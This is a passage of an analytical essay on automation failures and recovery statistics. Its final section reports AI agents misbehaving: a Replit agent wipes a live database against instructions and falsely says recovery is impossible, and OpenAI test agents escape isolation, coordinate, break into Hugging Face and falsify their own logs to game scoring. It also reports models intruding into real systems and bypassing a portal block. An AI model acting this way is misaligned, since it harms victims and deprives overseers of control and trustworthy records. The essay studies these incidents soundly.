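The fall would have been a record in points, as stated in the second step, but not in percentage terms. The Dow Jones index was down about 9 percent at its low, compared with a loss of 22.6 percent on 19 October 1987. Some trading would also have continued after the stock market closed, because E-Minis traded for another 15 minutes and then, with short breaks, through the night. CME's five-second pause would have worked at 3:59 p.m. as it did at 2:45, so futures prices could have rebounded well before Tokyo opened at 8 p.m. New York time.

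That rebound might have been weaker because fewer people trade futures in the evening, and a firm that buys them then cannot easily reduce its risk by selling the matching shares. Mutual funds also use closing prices to value their holdings, and brokers use them to decide which customers must put up more money. A very low close could therefore have forced some investors to sell the next morning even if they thought the fall was a mistake.

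Cliff and Northrop's third step is the weakest. They write that Tokyo's traders would have had "only one rational reaction: sell." But a fall without a plausible reason can also be an opportunity to buy, and American traders treated that afternoon's fall as one. Tokyo's traders would have had four hours to notice that Accenture, a large consulting company, had traded at one cent, which the Greek debt crisis could hardly explain.

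With a few hours to reflect, they still would not have had a reliable account of the crash, because regulators took almost five months to publish theirs. They would have heard rumors that terrorists had caused it or that a trader had made a typing error. The typing error story was false but might have reassured people.

In *The race to zero*, Haldane (2011), then a senior official at the Bank of England, gives a reason to doubt that waiting calms a market. He notes that the Flash Crash was over within an hour but warns that such effects need not be brief. In his model, the range over which a price may move during a period T grows in proportion to T^H. If price changes are random, H is 0.5, and a wait four times as long doubles the range. If large changes tend to follow one another, H is higher. At 0.9, the same wait makes the range about three and a half times as wide. The wider range could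 keep cautious buyers away, but it includes larger rebounds as well as larger falls.

A terrible close in New York would certainly have caused some selling. Tokyo shares fell about 3 percent on 7 May even though New York had recovered, and they would probably have fallen further if it hadn't. That is still far from the worst crash in history. In the morning, a 10 percent fall was enough to halt the US stock market for an hour. The next day was also a Friday, and European governments agreed on a €750 billion rescue fund over the weekend.

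Cliff and Northrop also quote a different worry from Bart Chilton, a commissioner at the US futures regulator. He thought that a crash in the morning, with European markets open, could have set off a global economic event. Trading in New York and London overlaps for about two hours, so a crash was much more likely to happen then than in the last 15 minutes of the day, the timing that worried Cliff and Northrop. But a morning crash would probably have done less harm, because there were more buyers in the morning and European traders would probably have seen prices recover within half an hour.

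A counterfactual with a better outcome is at least as plausible as either. On a calm day with more offers to buy, the mutual fund company's program might have sold its 75,000 contracts without causing a crash. The Greek crisis and the falling market, which make Cliff and Northrop's scenario so alarming, had already helped cause the actual crash.

The time of day probably spared the markets a bad night and further losses on 7 May. But the worst timing was unlikely, and several things besides timing would have helped keep a low close from leading to a global collapse.

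### If Knight had stopped its orders sooner or later

Knight lost about $10 million a minute. Popper (2012), in *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million*, calculated that rate from the firm's first estimate of its loss, and the SEC's later figure of $460 million gives almost the same result. At a constant rate, Knight would have lost about $204 million if it had stopped after 20 minutes and $920 million if it had stopped after 90.

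Knight probably did not lose money at a constant rate, because its own orders moved prices against it. If each share Knight buys raises the price by a small amount k, then buying Q shares means overpaying by an average of kQ/2 per share, or kQ²/2 in total. Doubling the number of shares therefore quadruples the overpayment. The attempted fix that activated the old code on seven more servers could also have made Knight lose money faster in the later minutes.

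Other effects work the opposite way. Investors send many orders at the opening, so fewer might have reached the faulty code later in the morning. As prices moved further from normal, other traders would also have had more reason to trade against Knight, which would have slowed the price movements.

This table shows how much the assumption matters. Each row is set to give a loss of $460 million at 45 minutes.

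| How the loss grows | Stop at 20 minutes | Stop at 90 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| With the square root of time (early minutes cost most) | $307 million | $651 million |
| In proportion to time | $204 million | $920 million |
| With the square of time (late minutes cost most) | $91 million | $1.84 billion |

Knight's actual loss exceeded its $289 million revenue for the previous quarter, and it needed $400 million from outside investors to continue. Ignoring other changes, the rescue left it with about $60 million less capital than before the failure. If Knight had stopped the failure after 20 minutes, losing $204 million, and received no rescue, it would have had $144 million less capital than it had after the actual rescue. It might therefore still have needed outside money, but far less of it, and its shareholders could have kept most of the company.

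After 90 minutes, Knight would have needed about $590 million to reach the same position even on the lowest estimate in the table, almost 50% more than the investors provided. On the middle estimate, it would have needed $860 million. Knight might still have found a buyer, but bankruptcy would have been much more likely.

Some failures happen too quickly for an early stop to help. Haldane mentions a US trading firm that became insolvent in 16 seconds in 2003, after an employee accidentally switched on an algorithm. The firm took 47 minutes to realize it was insolvent, but even stopping the algorithm after 20 minutes would not have saved it.

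The opening was a bad time for Knight's failure because so many orders arrive then. The timing wasn't a coincidence, because Knight had written the code for a new exchange program that started that morning. But the early hour left Knight almost six hours to sell unwanted shares before the close. If the orders had started at 3:15 p.m., the closing bell would have stopped them after 45 minutes even if no one had found the fault, but Knight would have had to hold much of its $6.65 billion in positions overnight.

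Timing mattered more to Knight than to the wider market, because half an hour could have decided whether the firm survived. But the time it took to stop the orders was mostly not luck, since a firm with a rule to disconnect first and investigate later could have stopped them in a few minutes.

### If CrowdStrike had sent its update at another hour

The faulty file was available from 12:09 a.m. to 1:27 a.m. on a Friday in New York. The release began just after 5 a.m. in London, noon in Singapore and 2 p.m. in Sydney. Computers that were switched off or asleep for those 78 minutes did not receive it. These would have included many office desktops and laptops in America and Europe. Servers, airport systems and hospital computers run all night, so the timing did little to protect them.

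A hypothetical company in New York has 100 servers, which are always on, and 1,000 office computers. If the file is released at midnight, when 100 of the office computers are on, 200 machines receive it. If it is released at 10 a.m., when 900 are on, 1,000 machines receive it. At ten minutes per repair, the night release takes about 33 hours of work to fix and the daytime release about 167. The real ratio depends on how many employees leave their computers on, and nobody has published it for CrowdStrike's customers.

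American organizations also had time to prepare because the failure happened overnight. Technicians could start with shared servers, including those that held the recovery keys for encrypted laptops, before most employees arrived. Hospitals could decide which operations to postpone before the patients were under anesthetic. In Asia and Australia, the failure interrupted people at work.

A daytime release would have had some advantages. CrowdStrike is an American company, so more of its staff would have been at work to notice the crashes and withdraw the file. But a faster withdrawal helps only computers that have not yet downloaded the file, and it would have saved few of them if most online computers fetch a new file within minutes. More of the customers' technicians would also have been at work, though probably not five times as many.

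The release could also have come at a better time. A day later, it would have been Saturday in Sydney and Singapore, and many of the office computers that crashed there would have been off. Friday was also a bad day for airlines because many people travel at the start of a summer weekend, but the weekend gave other businesses two extra days for repairs.

Eastern US office hours make up 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so a release at a random hour has about a 1 in 4 chance of falling within them. If American engineers send most of the files while they are at work, the chance is higher. A release at a worse hour was therefore much more plausible than the last-minute stock market crash. Unless CrowdStrike chose the hour to protect its American customers, those customers were lucky. Even a deliberate choice would have left customers elsewhere exposed, because the company has customers all over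 the world and they are never all asleep at once.

The hour of the release probably had a large effect on how many computers crashed and how much work people lost. If the release had come during the day in America, recovery would have taken longer, but the outage would still have ended.

### If Hawaii's alert had come on another day

Hawaii's alert went out at 8:07 on a Saturday morning, when many families were at home together and fewer people were driving to work than on a weekday. At the same hour on a Monday, parents would have been taking their children to school or would have just dropped them off, and some would have sped back to get them. Road accidents would have been more likely, although teachers and employers could have helped spread the news that the alert was false.

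At 3 a.m. the roads would have been emptier, but people would have woken to the warning in the dark, and fewer of them would have been following the news or social media. Officials would also have been harder to reach. The shift change at the emergency agency contributed to the misunderstanding about the drill, but it probably also meant that more staff than usual were there to deal with the mistake.

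The tension with North Korea made the alert much more believable and so more frightening. But the alert would probably not have happened in a calmer year, because Hawaii was practicing for a missile attack because of that tension. Imagining the same false alert without the crisis therefore changes its cause as well as its circumstances, as does imagining the 2017 ransomware attack before the leak.

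The alert was less likely to start a war than it might seem, because the US military watches for missile launches with its own satellites and radar and does not rely on a state's messages to mobile phones. Its commanders could see that nobody had launched a missile. The people of Hawaii could not, so they were still at risk from panic, injury and stress.

A real missile test at the same moment would have made the situation more confusing. If North Korea carried out 20 tests a year, roughly as many as in 2017, the chance of one happening during a given 38 minutes would be about 1 in 700. Even then, the military could have tracked the missile and worked out where it was going. North Korea's leaders had poorer information and might have taken the alert as a sign that the United States was preparing to attack, but this would have mattered only if they had acted on it within 38 minutes, against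 a much stronger enemy.

For the public, Hawaii's false alert came at a fairly good time, a Saturday morning, though in a very bad month. A weekday alert might have caused more injuries. A false alarm in the military's own warning system would be far more dangerous during a crisis, because commanders might act on it. Hawaii's alert is not evidence of how such an alarm would end.

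## How much four recoveries can prove

Four recoveries in four failures are too few to show whether the systems almost always recover or recover little more than half the time. They are even less informative if people chose the cases for their good outcomes. Larger samples exist, but they mostly cover brief episodes in financial markets.

### What follows from four out of four

Suppose every error of this kind has the same probability p of ending in an unrecovered failure, and the four cases are independent. The probability that all four recover is then (1 − p)⁴. A common way to set an upper limit on p is to find the value at which this result would occur only 5 percent of the time:

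(1 − p)⁴ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.53

By this standard, the four recoveries rule out a failure probability above 53 percent and nothing lower. The limit falls slowly as recoveries accumulate.

| Recoveries without a single failure | 95% upper bound on the probability of failure |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

At a rate of four famous failures in 14 years, it would take about a thousand years to collect 299.

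The upper bound is a pessimistic limit. A best guess requires some belief about p before seeing the cases. One simple choice is a uniform prior, which treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n cases with k unrecovered failures, the average value of p is (k + 1)/(n + 2). For four recoveries, this average is 1/6, or about 17 percent. If Knight counts as unrecovered because its shareholders lost most of the company, the average doubles to 1/3 and the upper bound rises to 75 percent.

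The 1/6 figure also depends heavily on the prior, which averages 50 percent. Someone who already expects 1 failure in 100, with about as much confidence as 100 earlier cases would justify, ends up at 1 in 104. The four recoveries rightly make little difference to that person's estimate.

The two assumptions behind the arithmetic are also doubtful. A stock exchange and a missile alert system surely do not have the same p. The Flash Crash and Knight's failure happened in the same market within about two years, so they are not fully independent. Counting them as one case raises the upper bound to 63 percent.

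### How the choice of cases changes the evidence

Another approach is to compare the hypothesis that coupled systems recover from such errors 99 percent of the time with the hypothesis that they recover 70 percent of the time. Four recoveries have a probability of 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.96 under the first hypothesis and 0.70⁴ ≈ 0.24 under the second, a ratio of 4. Someone who considered the two equally likely beforehand should now give the first a probability of 80 percent. Someone who considered the first one-tenth as likely as the second should now give it 29 percent.

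This calculation assumes that nobody looked at the endings when choosing the cases. Suppose instead that someone searched for automation failures that ended well and stopped after finding four. Even a 70 percent recovery rate leaves plenty of recoveries to find, so the probability of ending up with four is 1 under either hypothesis. The ratio is then also 1, and the list is no evidence about how often systems recover.

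Real selection is probably somewhere in between. Let r be the recovery rate, and let s be an unrecovered failure's chance of being listed divided by a recovered failure's chance. The share of recoveries among listed cases is r/(r + s(1 − r)). Applying this formula to both hypotheses gives the following ratios.

| Chance of listing an unrecovered failure, relative to a recovered one (s) | Likelihood ratio from four recoveries |
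|---|---|
| 0 (never listed) | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.1 |
| 1 (no selection) | 4.0 |
| 3 (listed more readily) | 24 |

The last row shows that selection can also strengthen the evidence. Disasters attract attention, and if people had been looking for the worst automation failures, four recoveries would be quite strong evidence of resilience.

These four cases were probably chosen because they ended in recovery. A stock market crash, a broker's old code, a missile alert and a computer outage have little in common except that machines spread an error quickly and the failure then ended. People also tend to classify disasters in other ways. They discuss a plane crash as an aviation accident, for example, even if software caused it, so it may be left out of a list of automation failures.

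### The Boeing 737 MAX and Optus

The two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX are an example. *The fair reward problem* (2019), a paper on judging merit separately from outcomes, mentions a claim that competition led Boeing to enlarge and move the plane's engines without redesigning its fuselage. Boeing added software called MCAS to compensate for the new engines' effect on handling. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time and pushed the nose down when that sensor indicated the nose was too high.

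On 29 October 2018, a sensor on a Lion Air jet gave a false reading soon after takeoff. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the pilots countered it more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea. On 10 March 2019, another false reading led to the crash of an Ethiopian Airlines jet. The two crashes killed 346 people.

Each crash fits the definition of a cascade. One wrong reading caused wrong commands and confusing alarms, and the commands moved part of the tail until the pilots could no longer control the plane. But each cascade stayed within one aircraft. Boeing had built the same design flaw into every 737 MAX, which is closer to a very slow fan-out.

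The Lion Air jet had survived the same fault the day before it crashed, so a count of outcomes that evening would have shown one failure and one recovery. The crew on that earlier flight, with an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, switched off the motor that MCAS was using and flew on to Jakarta. The captain's written report did not mention switching off the motor, and the airline put the plane back into service.

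Optus, an Australian phone company, had a different kind of failure on 18 September 2025, when a firewall upgrade blocked emergency calls from several states and territories for more than half a day. Optus's monitoring did not raise an alarm because ordinary calls still worked, and its call center did not pass on warnings from customers. Hundreds of emergency calls failed, and reports linked at least two deaths to the outage.

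The Optus outage was not a cascade, because one blocked call did not cause another to fail. The company's slow response made the outage longer, but the staff who missed the warnings made separate mistakes. But leaving Optus off the list for this reason would be inconsistent, since Hawaii's alert and the CrowdStrike outage were not cascades either.

Optus even had a bounded outcome, because the failure ended and normal service returned the same day. By that standard it is a fifth recovery, which seems wrong when people may have died for lack of an ambulance. Anyone who counts the original four but excludes Optus is probably also requiring that the harm be mild. The 737 MAX is harder to classify because the two planes were lost, but the model returned to service in the United States after regulators had grounded it for about 20 months.

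With a uniform prior, adding Optus as a recovery and the 737 MAX as one unrecovered failure raises the average from 17 percent to 25 percent. Counting both as unrecovered raises it to 38 percent. None of these figures is very reliable, because hand-picking disasters is no better than hand-picking recoveries. They mainly show how easily two more cases can change the result.

A better sample would include every failure above a certain size, recorded before anyone knew how it would end. *Close Calls in Cyberspace* (van Steen, Wolbers and Del-Real, 2026) describes a proposal for a cyber reporting system modeled on aviation's system for reporting safety problems. It also cites an argument that victims will share information about near misses more openly, because at least one of their defenses worked. That is plausible, but if companies reported only their near misses, the sample would have a new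 bias.

### Larger samples from financial markets

Financial markets produce far more data. In *Financial Black Swans Driven by Ultrafast Machine Ecology*, the physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues analyzed 18,520 sudden movements in share prices between 2006 and 2011, an average of more than ten per trading day. The crashes lasted less than 650 milliseconds and the upward spikes less than 950, and almost nobody noticed them at the time.

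If we treat all 18,520 events as independent recoveries, the upper bound on the probability that such an event leads to a lasting crisis is about 1 in 6,200. The events are so frequent that this probability would still allow a crisis about every two years, and counting thousands of tiny events does not lengthen the period observed.

The tiny events also ended differently from the Flash Crash. Johnson and colleagues argue that at these speeds markets change abruptly from a mix of people and machines to machines alone. No person can respond in 650 milliseconds, so the 18,520 events provide no evidence about whether traders will check their data and come back, as they did on 6 May 2010.

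Johnson and colleagues found that the ten companies most susceptible to the small events were major international banks. They suggested a hidden connection between these events and the financial crisis that followed, rather than treating the events as a sign of health. The banks' troubles could also have caused the small events, since shares in troubled banks swing more sharply at every timescale.

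Some larger episodes resemble the Flash Crash more closely. On 15 October 2014, the yield on ten-year US Treasury bonds fell by 0.16 percentage points and rebounded within 12 minutes, with no obvious news to explain it. On 7 October 2016, the British pound fell about 9 percent against the dollar in early Asian trading and regained much of the loss within minutes. A pause in CME's currency futures may have made the pound's fall worse, because some dealers relied on futures prices and stopped trading without them. Someone who studied only the Flash Crash would have formed too favorable an impression of pauses.

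The crypto crash of 10 October 2025 followed a threat by President Trump to impose new tariffs on China. Many traders had bought with borrowed money. A trader who puts up $1,000 and borrows $9,000 loses the whole stake if the price falls 10 percent, so the exchange automatically sells the holding before that happens. Each sale lowers the price and may trigger another, in a cascade. Exchanges closed more than $19 billion of such positions within a day, including some profitable ones that they closed to cover other traders' losses. The major exchanges survived, but a later rise in prices could not help traders whose holdings had already been sold.

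Adding these three episodes to the original four gives seven recoveries and an upper bound of 35 percent. But the selection problem is worse here, because "flash crash" normally means a fast fall followed by a fast rebound. When prices fall fast and stay down, people call it a crash. A search for flash crashes would therefore miss the collapse of the digital currency TerraUSD and its sister token Luna, which lost almost all their value within days in May 2022 and never recovered, wiping out about $40 billion.

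### Why small failures reveal little about large ones

Suppose each of a company's failures has a 99.9 percent chance of costing $1 million and a 0.1 percent chance of costing $10 billion. The average cost is about $11 million. After 500 failures, there is a 61 percent chance that none has been a large one, in which case even accurate records would show an average of $1 million, about one-eleventh of the true figure.

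Failure sizes like these have a heavy tail, meaning that very large failures are rare but account for much of the total. The branching model has such a tail when each failure causes almost one more on average.

Blackouts are a real example. Aaron Clauset, Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman fitted several distributions to 211 US blackouts between 1984 and 2002 in *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data* (2009). For blackouts affecting more than about 230,000 customers, a power law fitted well. Under their estimate, the probability that one of these blackouts affects more than x customers is roughly:

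P(X > x) = (x/230,000)^(−1.3)

A blackout ten times as large is therefore only about 20 times as rare. If the formula holds for all sizes above the threshold, the largest 1 percent of these blackouts account for about 35 percent of the customers affected. Someone who has seen four of these blackouts has a 96 percent chance of having seen none of the largest 1 percent.

The largest blackout in the data affected 7.5 million customers. The North American blackout of 2003, the year after the data ended, was clearly much larger, even allowing that one customer may be a whole household.

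Small failures can help predict large ones if the same process causes both, because their sizes help to estimate how quickly the probability falls as size increases. But the estimate from the blackout data was uncertain. The exponent could easily have been 1.0 or 1.6 instead of 1.3. A blackout a hundred times the threshold has a probability of 1 in 100 if the exponent is 1.0, but about 1 in 1,600 if it is 1.6. Clauset and colleagues also could not rule out other distributions, including some with fewer giant blackouts.

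Knowing that small failures ended is little help. Nearly all blackouts, for example, end eventually. The number of people who lose power first is much more informative, but a count of recoveries leaves it out.

### How people interpret near misses

People do not usually work through this arithmetic when a failure ends well. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied decisions about evacuating a home before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. Their participants ranged from ordinary people to those with expertise. Across these groups and settings, people made riskier choices if they saw a near miss as a disaster avoided rather than one that almost happened.

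Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) had already found a similar effect: people were less likely to buy flood insurance if they had information about earlier near misses. Newswise reported that participants who had experienced a near miss saw less risk even when they had information suggesting it was high.

In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, Dillon and Tinsley (2015) looked for an explanation by comparing people who knew of a harmless near miss in an earlier hurricane, people who knew of a near miss with obvious bad consequences, and people with no such information. Those who knew only of a harmless near miss were least likely to protect themselves. Their general willingness to take risks had not changed, but they felt more optimistic, which helped to explain their choices. Dillon believes that near misses change how dangerous an event feels more than how likely people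 think it is. If so, giving people more accurate probabilities may not be enough to correct the effect.

Some people also seem more inclined than others to find near misses reassuring. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a ten-item questionnaire that measures this tendency, developed with 298 online respondents. Their scores helped predict how they would respond to an imagined near miss. Two experts could therefore disagree about the four recoveries partly because of temperament. Investors may lean toward reassurance. Van Steen and colleagues cite a study in which investors valued a company's shares more highly after it narrowly escaped a ransomware attack than if nobody had attacked it.

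Most of this evidence comes from imagined situations. In *Near-losses in insurance markets*, Heinrich, Seifert and Then (2019) used real money. Their 160 participants watched a roulette wheel with 18 fields, one of which cost anyone without insurance 18 units of experimental currency. Insurance was therefore worth 1 unit on average. A near-loss occurred when the wheel stopped on a field next to the losing one.

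Near-losses had no significant effect on what participants privately said the insurance was worth to them. When participants traded insurance with one another, buyers offered 0.26 units more after a near-loss, compared with an average offer of about 2.2. These buyers became more cautious, the opposite of what Tinsley and colleagues found. One possible reason is that each buyer expected the others to react. Another is that a wheel stopping one field away looks like a loss that almost happened, although Heinrich and colleagues did not test how participants saw it.

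Field evidence is mixed too. In 1996, people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. A 1998 study described by Dillon found that the unnecessary evacuation played only a minor role in their decisions when Hurricane Fran approached later that year.

The experiments do not prove that people are wrong to find a recovery reassuring. On a roulette wheel, everyone knows the chance of a loss is 1 in 18, so a near-loss should not change anyone's estimate of it. Sandman's point about unknown ratios applies to stock markets and software updates. There, people are wrong only if they give a recovery too much weight.

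People can also give near misses too much weight as warnings. Tinsley writes that many, if not most, man-made disasters follow near misses, but this does not mean that most near misses lead to disasters. If every disaster follows ten near misses and another 10,000 near misses lead to nothing, someone who looks only at the disasters will greatly overestimate how often near misses lead to them.

### When repeated recovery is good evidence

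Defenders of the resilience reading can reasonably reply that counting recoveries considers only outcomes, when people often know how the system works. If a recovery depended on a known mechanism that people have tested in many conditions, those tests count as evidence too. People judge household circuit breakers by such tests, in which manufacturers deliberately overload the breakers and check that they cut the current.

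Testing parts separately can also require far fewer trials. Suppose an error causes an unrecovered failure only if an automatic safeguard and a human backup both fail. If the safeguard works in 299 tests out of 299, the upper bound on its failure rate is 1 percent. If the backup works in 29 out of 29, the bound is about 10 percent. If the two fail independently, they will both fail at most about 0.1 percent of the time. It took 328 tests to reach this figure, whereas counting whole recoveries would have taken 2,995. (The confidence in the combined figure is somewhat lower, because both bounds have to hold at once.)

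The assumption of independence is the weak point, because one outage may disable both the safeguard and the tools engineers need for the repair, as the AWS failure partly did. The tests therefore need to include failures that affect both.

One large failure can also contain many tests of the same repair. After the CrowdStrike outage, people got almost all of the roughly 8.5 million affected computers running again. This is excellent evidence that a computer with that fault can be repaired, but the outage is only one test of whether airlines and hospitals can cope while millions of computers are down.

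Knowing how a recovery happened can also make it less reassuring. Van Steen and colleagues describe how Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, stopped the WannaCry ransomware from spreading in 2017 by registering a web address he had noticed it was trying to contact. In a 2016 theft from Bangladesh's central bank, an employee of Deutsche Bank questioned a payment because the thieves had misspelled "foundation" as "fandation", which prevented the loss of about $850 million more. Alert staff are a real protection, but both recoveries also depended on a mistake by the attackers. Even a hundred recoveries of this kind would be weak evidence that staff could stop an attack without such a mistake.

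*The fair reward problem* describes how engineers in nuclear power and other hazardous industries can score a near miss by the probability that it would have become an accident, given what had already gone wrong. Ten near misses with a 10 percent chance each would produce one accident on average, but there is a 35 percent chance that they produce none. In that case, a simple count would record ten successes, while the scores would still show that something needs fixing. The method requires a good model of how accidents develop, which exists for reactors but not for the stock market.

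A mechanism that looks reliable on paper may not have been tested under the right conditions. Boeing had relied on pilots to counter MCAS if it activated by mistake. It had tested this in a simulator, but according to the US National Transportation Safety Board, those tests did not include the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off. Boeing later changed MCAS to compare two sensors, limited how often it could activate and made sure that pilots could overpower it. Engineers can test these changes by feeding the software a false reading, without waiting for a sensor to fail in flight.

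## Whether an AI-driven failure would stop in the same ways

Five things ended or limited the earlier failures: someone noticed, someone stopped the source, a correction reached the people or machines affected, people could undo much of the harm, and someone could bear the loss. All five can still work when an AI system causes the failure, but how well they work depends on whether the system takes one wrong action or keeps acting. A single wrong action is much like a faulty update, and restoring a good backup usually repairs the damage. An AI agent that keeps acting may find another route after people close the first, and some intrusions by such agents in 2026 went unnoticed for months.

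An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses the steps of a task and carries them out, for example by running commands on a computer. It can do damage without any lasting goal of its own.

### When an agent takes one wrong action

Replit sells an AI agent that writes software. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was using it to build an application whose database held records on about 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. He had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission, but it ran a command that emptied the live database. When he asked about recovering the data, the agent told him it was impossible. Lemkin tried the standard rollback function anyway, and it worked.

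Lemkin noticed the loss because he was working with the agent at the time. The damage came from a single command, so there was nothing left to stop. The repair depended on a saved copy that the command had not touched. That part of the recovery counts as resilience, because Replit kept such copies to protect against any mistake, and they would have worked just as well if Lemkin had typed the command himself.

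The agent's false answer was a new problem. Knight Capital's old code sent bad orders, but it did not produce misleading advice for the staff trying to fix them. A less persistent customer might have believed the agent and given up on data that was still there. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized and said the company would separate development databases from live ones, a precaution software companies were taking long before they had AI agents.

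In the same month, a product manager named Anuraag Gupta asked Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had succeeded. It gave every file the same name, so each one overwrote the one before, and Gupta lost nearly all of them. The mistake was no worse than the one at Replit, but Gupta had no saved copy to restore.

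A case from early 2026 falls between these two. Alexey Grigorev, who runs free online courses, let Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code manage the cloud setup behind his website. The agent ran a command that deleted the live system, including a database with two and a half years of students' work, and the automatic backups were lost too. Staff at Amazon Web Services found a copy that Grigorev could not see from his own account and restored it about a day later. He was lucky, because he had not arranged or known about that copy, but Amazon's ability to find it may well help other customers too.

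A backup protects against an agent only if the agent cannot delete it. Organizations already know how to make such backups because they need the same protection against careless employees and criminals. Single wrong actions by AI therefore look fairly manageable where the harm is to data. A payment to a stranger or an overdose from a medical pump would be much harder to repair.

### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

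In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses, with many of its usual safeguards switched off. The company meant to keep the agents off the internet and separate from one another, but agents found ways to communicate, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

Nobody had told the agents to attack the company. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, trace the attack to test tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. Many agents looked for a way to cheat, and the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. The investigators work for METR and Redwood Research, two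 organizations that study AI risks. They had six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI tools to read the records, and did not examine OpenAI's handling of the incident.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits the company's AI-assisted monitoring with noticing the intrusion. At that point Hugging Face did not know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, a day after an alert about unusual activity on its own systems.

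The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also obtained passwords, other credentials and a limited amount of internal data. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models on its platform.

### The incidents that nobody had noticed

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to check 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which its models broke into the real systems of three organizations. The models were told they had no internet access, but they had it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company.

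In four of these runs, a model obtained credentials and reached several hundred rows of one organization's live data. In another, a model published a harmful software package on PyPI, a public library of code. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before PyPI's automatic security removed it. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into the company's network. In the last run, a model searched about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it found evidence that the target was real.

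OpenAI also reviewed its earlier tests and found that an agent had entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. The agent was researching public spending on medicine, and the portal had blocked its access to some of the information. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent viewed aggregate health statistics and internal file names. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that the agent also wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, and Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

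| Incident in 2026 | When the access happened | Who noticed, and when | When the victim knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Mainly 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July | By 16 July, but not who was responsible until 20 July |
| Anthropic's tests | From April | Anthropic, 23 to 24 July | 27 July for two organizations; Anthropic had not reached the third by 30 July |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI, 11 August | 10 September |

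### Whether anyone notices

The agents that broke into Hugging Face acted far more slowly than the trading programs in the Flash Crash. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, or two or three a minute. The incident unfolded over days rather than seconds, but the main intrusion fell on a weekend. Hugging Face has since improved its system so that a serious alert reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

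The Australian government and the two organizations Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything. An agent that reads a few files on a website is much harder to notice than millions of crashed computers or a missile warning on every phone. Hugging Face may have noticed partly because the attack on it was much larger. If so, small intrusions are the most likely to go unnoticed, and they can still matter if the files are important.

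Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test but advised that there was no need to stop it.

Knight's staff generally hadn't read the e-mails that could have warned them. OpenAI's staff investigated their alert but reached the wrong conclusion, and another alert might not have changed it. The mistake was easy to make because a test of hacking ability is supposed to produce attacks.

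OpenAI has a tool that checks models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but was not using it on these tests. The company estimates that the tool's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate after learning what had gone wrong, and someone would still have had to act on the alert.

The agents also worked on altering the records of their own actions, because they expected the test's scoring system to check those records. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated. All of these were small, but they weaken the assumption in the earlier recoveries that the fault does not alter the evidence. CrowdStrike's engineers could rely on that assumption while they looked for the faulty file. People who investigate an AI agent need records that the agent cannot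 edit.

### Whether stopping the source is enough

The exchange of messages among OpenAI's agents was a cascade. One agent left a request for help on 8 July, more than 50 agents were taking part within a few hours, and hundreds more joined over the next three days. Each new agent could share what it had found, so the group did things no single agent could have done.

OpenAI had already shut down an earlier version of this message board without fully understanding what it was. On 5 July it took offline the software service that the agents were misusing, and rebuilding the service wiped their messages. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found a new way to exchange messages and were back on the internet. The model behind most of them had been trained while the earlier message board existed, so deleting the messages did not remove whatever the model had learned from using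 it. Withdrawing CrowdStrike's faulty file worked better because the file could not recreate itself.

The attack on Hugging Face wound down after many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues don't know why those runs ended. If the runs reached a time limit that OpenAI applies to every test, the limit was a safeguard and would probably work again. If they ended because of an unrelated fault, Hugging Face was lucky. Its staff also removed the agents' access and rebuilt the affected machines, which would have protected it if the agents had returned.

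Other agents were still active inside OpenAI's network on 19 July. Some used a different model and got in with material earlier agents had left behind. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. The company reported that it had shut down all work with the family of models mainly responsible by 23 July, then found and stopped one more version on 29 July.

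OpenAI could do all this because the agents were running on computers it controlled. A company would have the same advantage with most AI services it runs for its customers. If anyone can download a model, its developer can publish a corrected version but cannot switch off copies on other people's machines.

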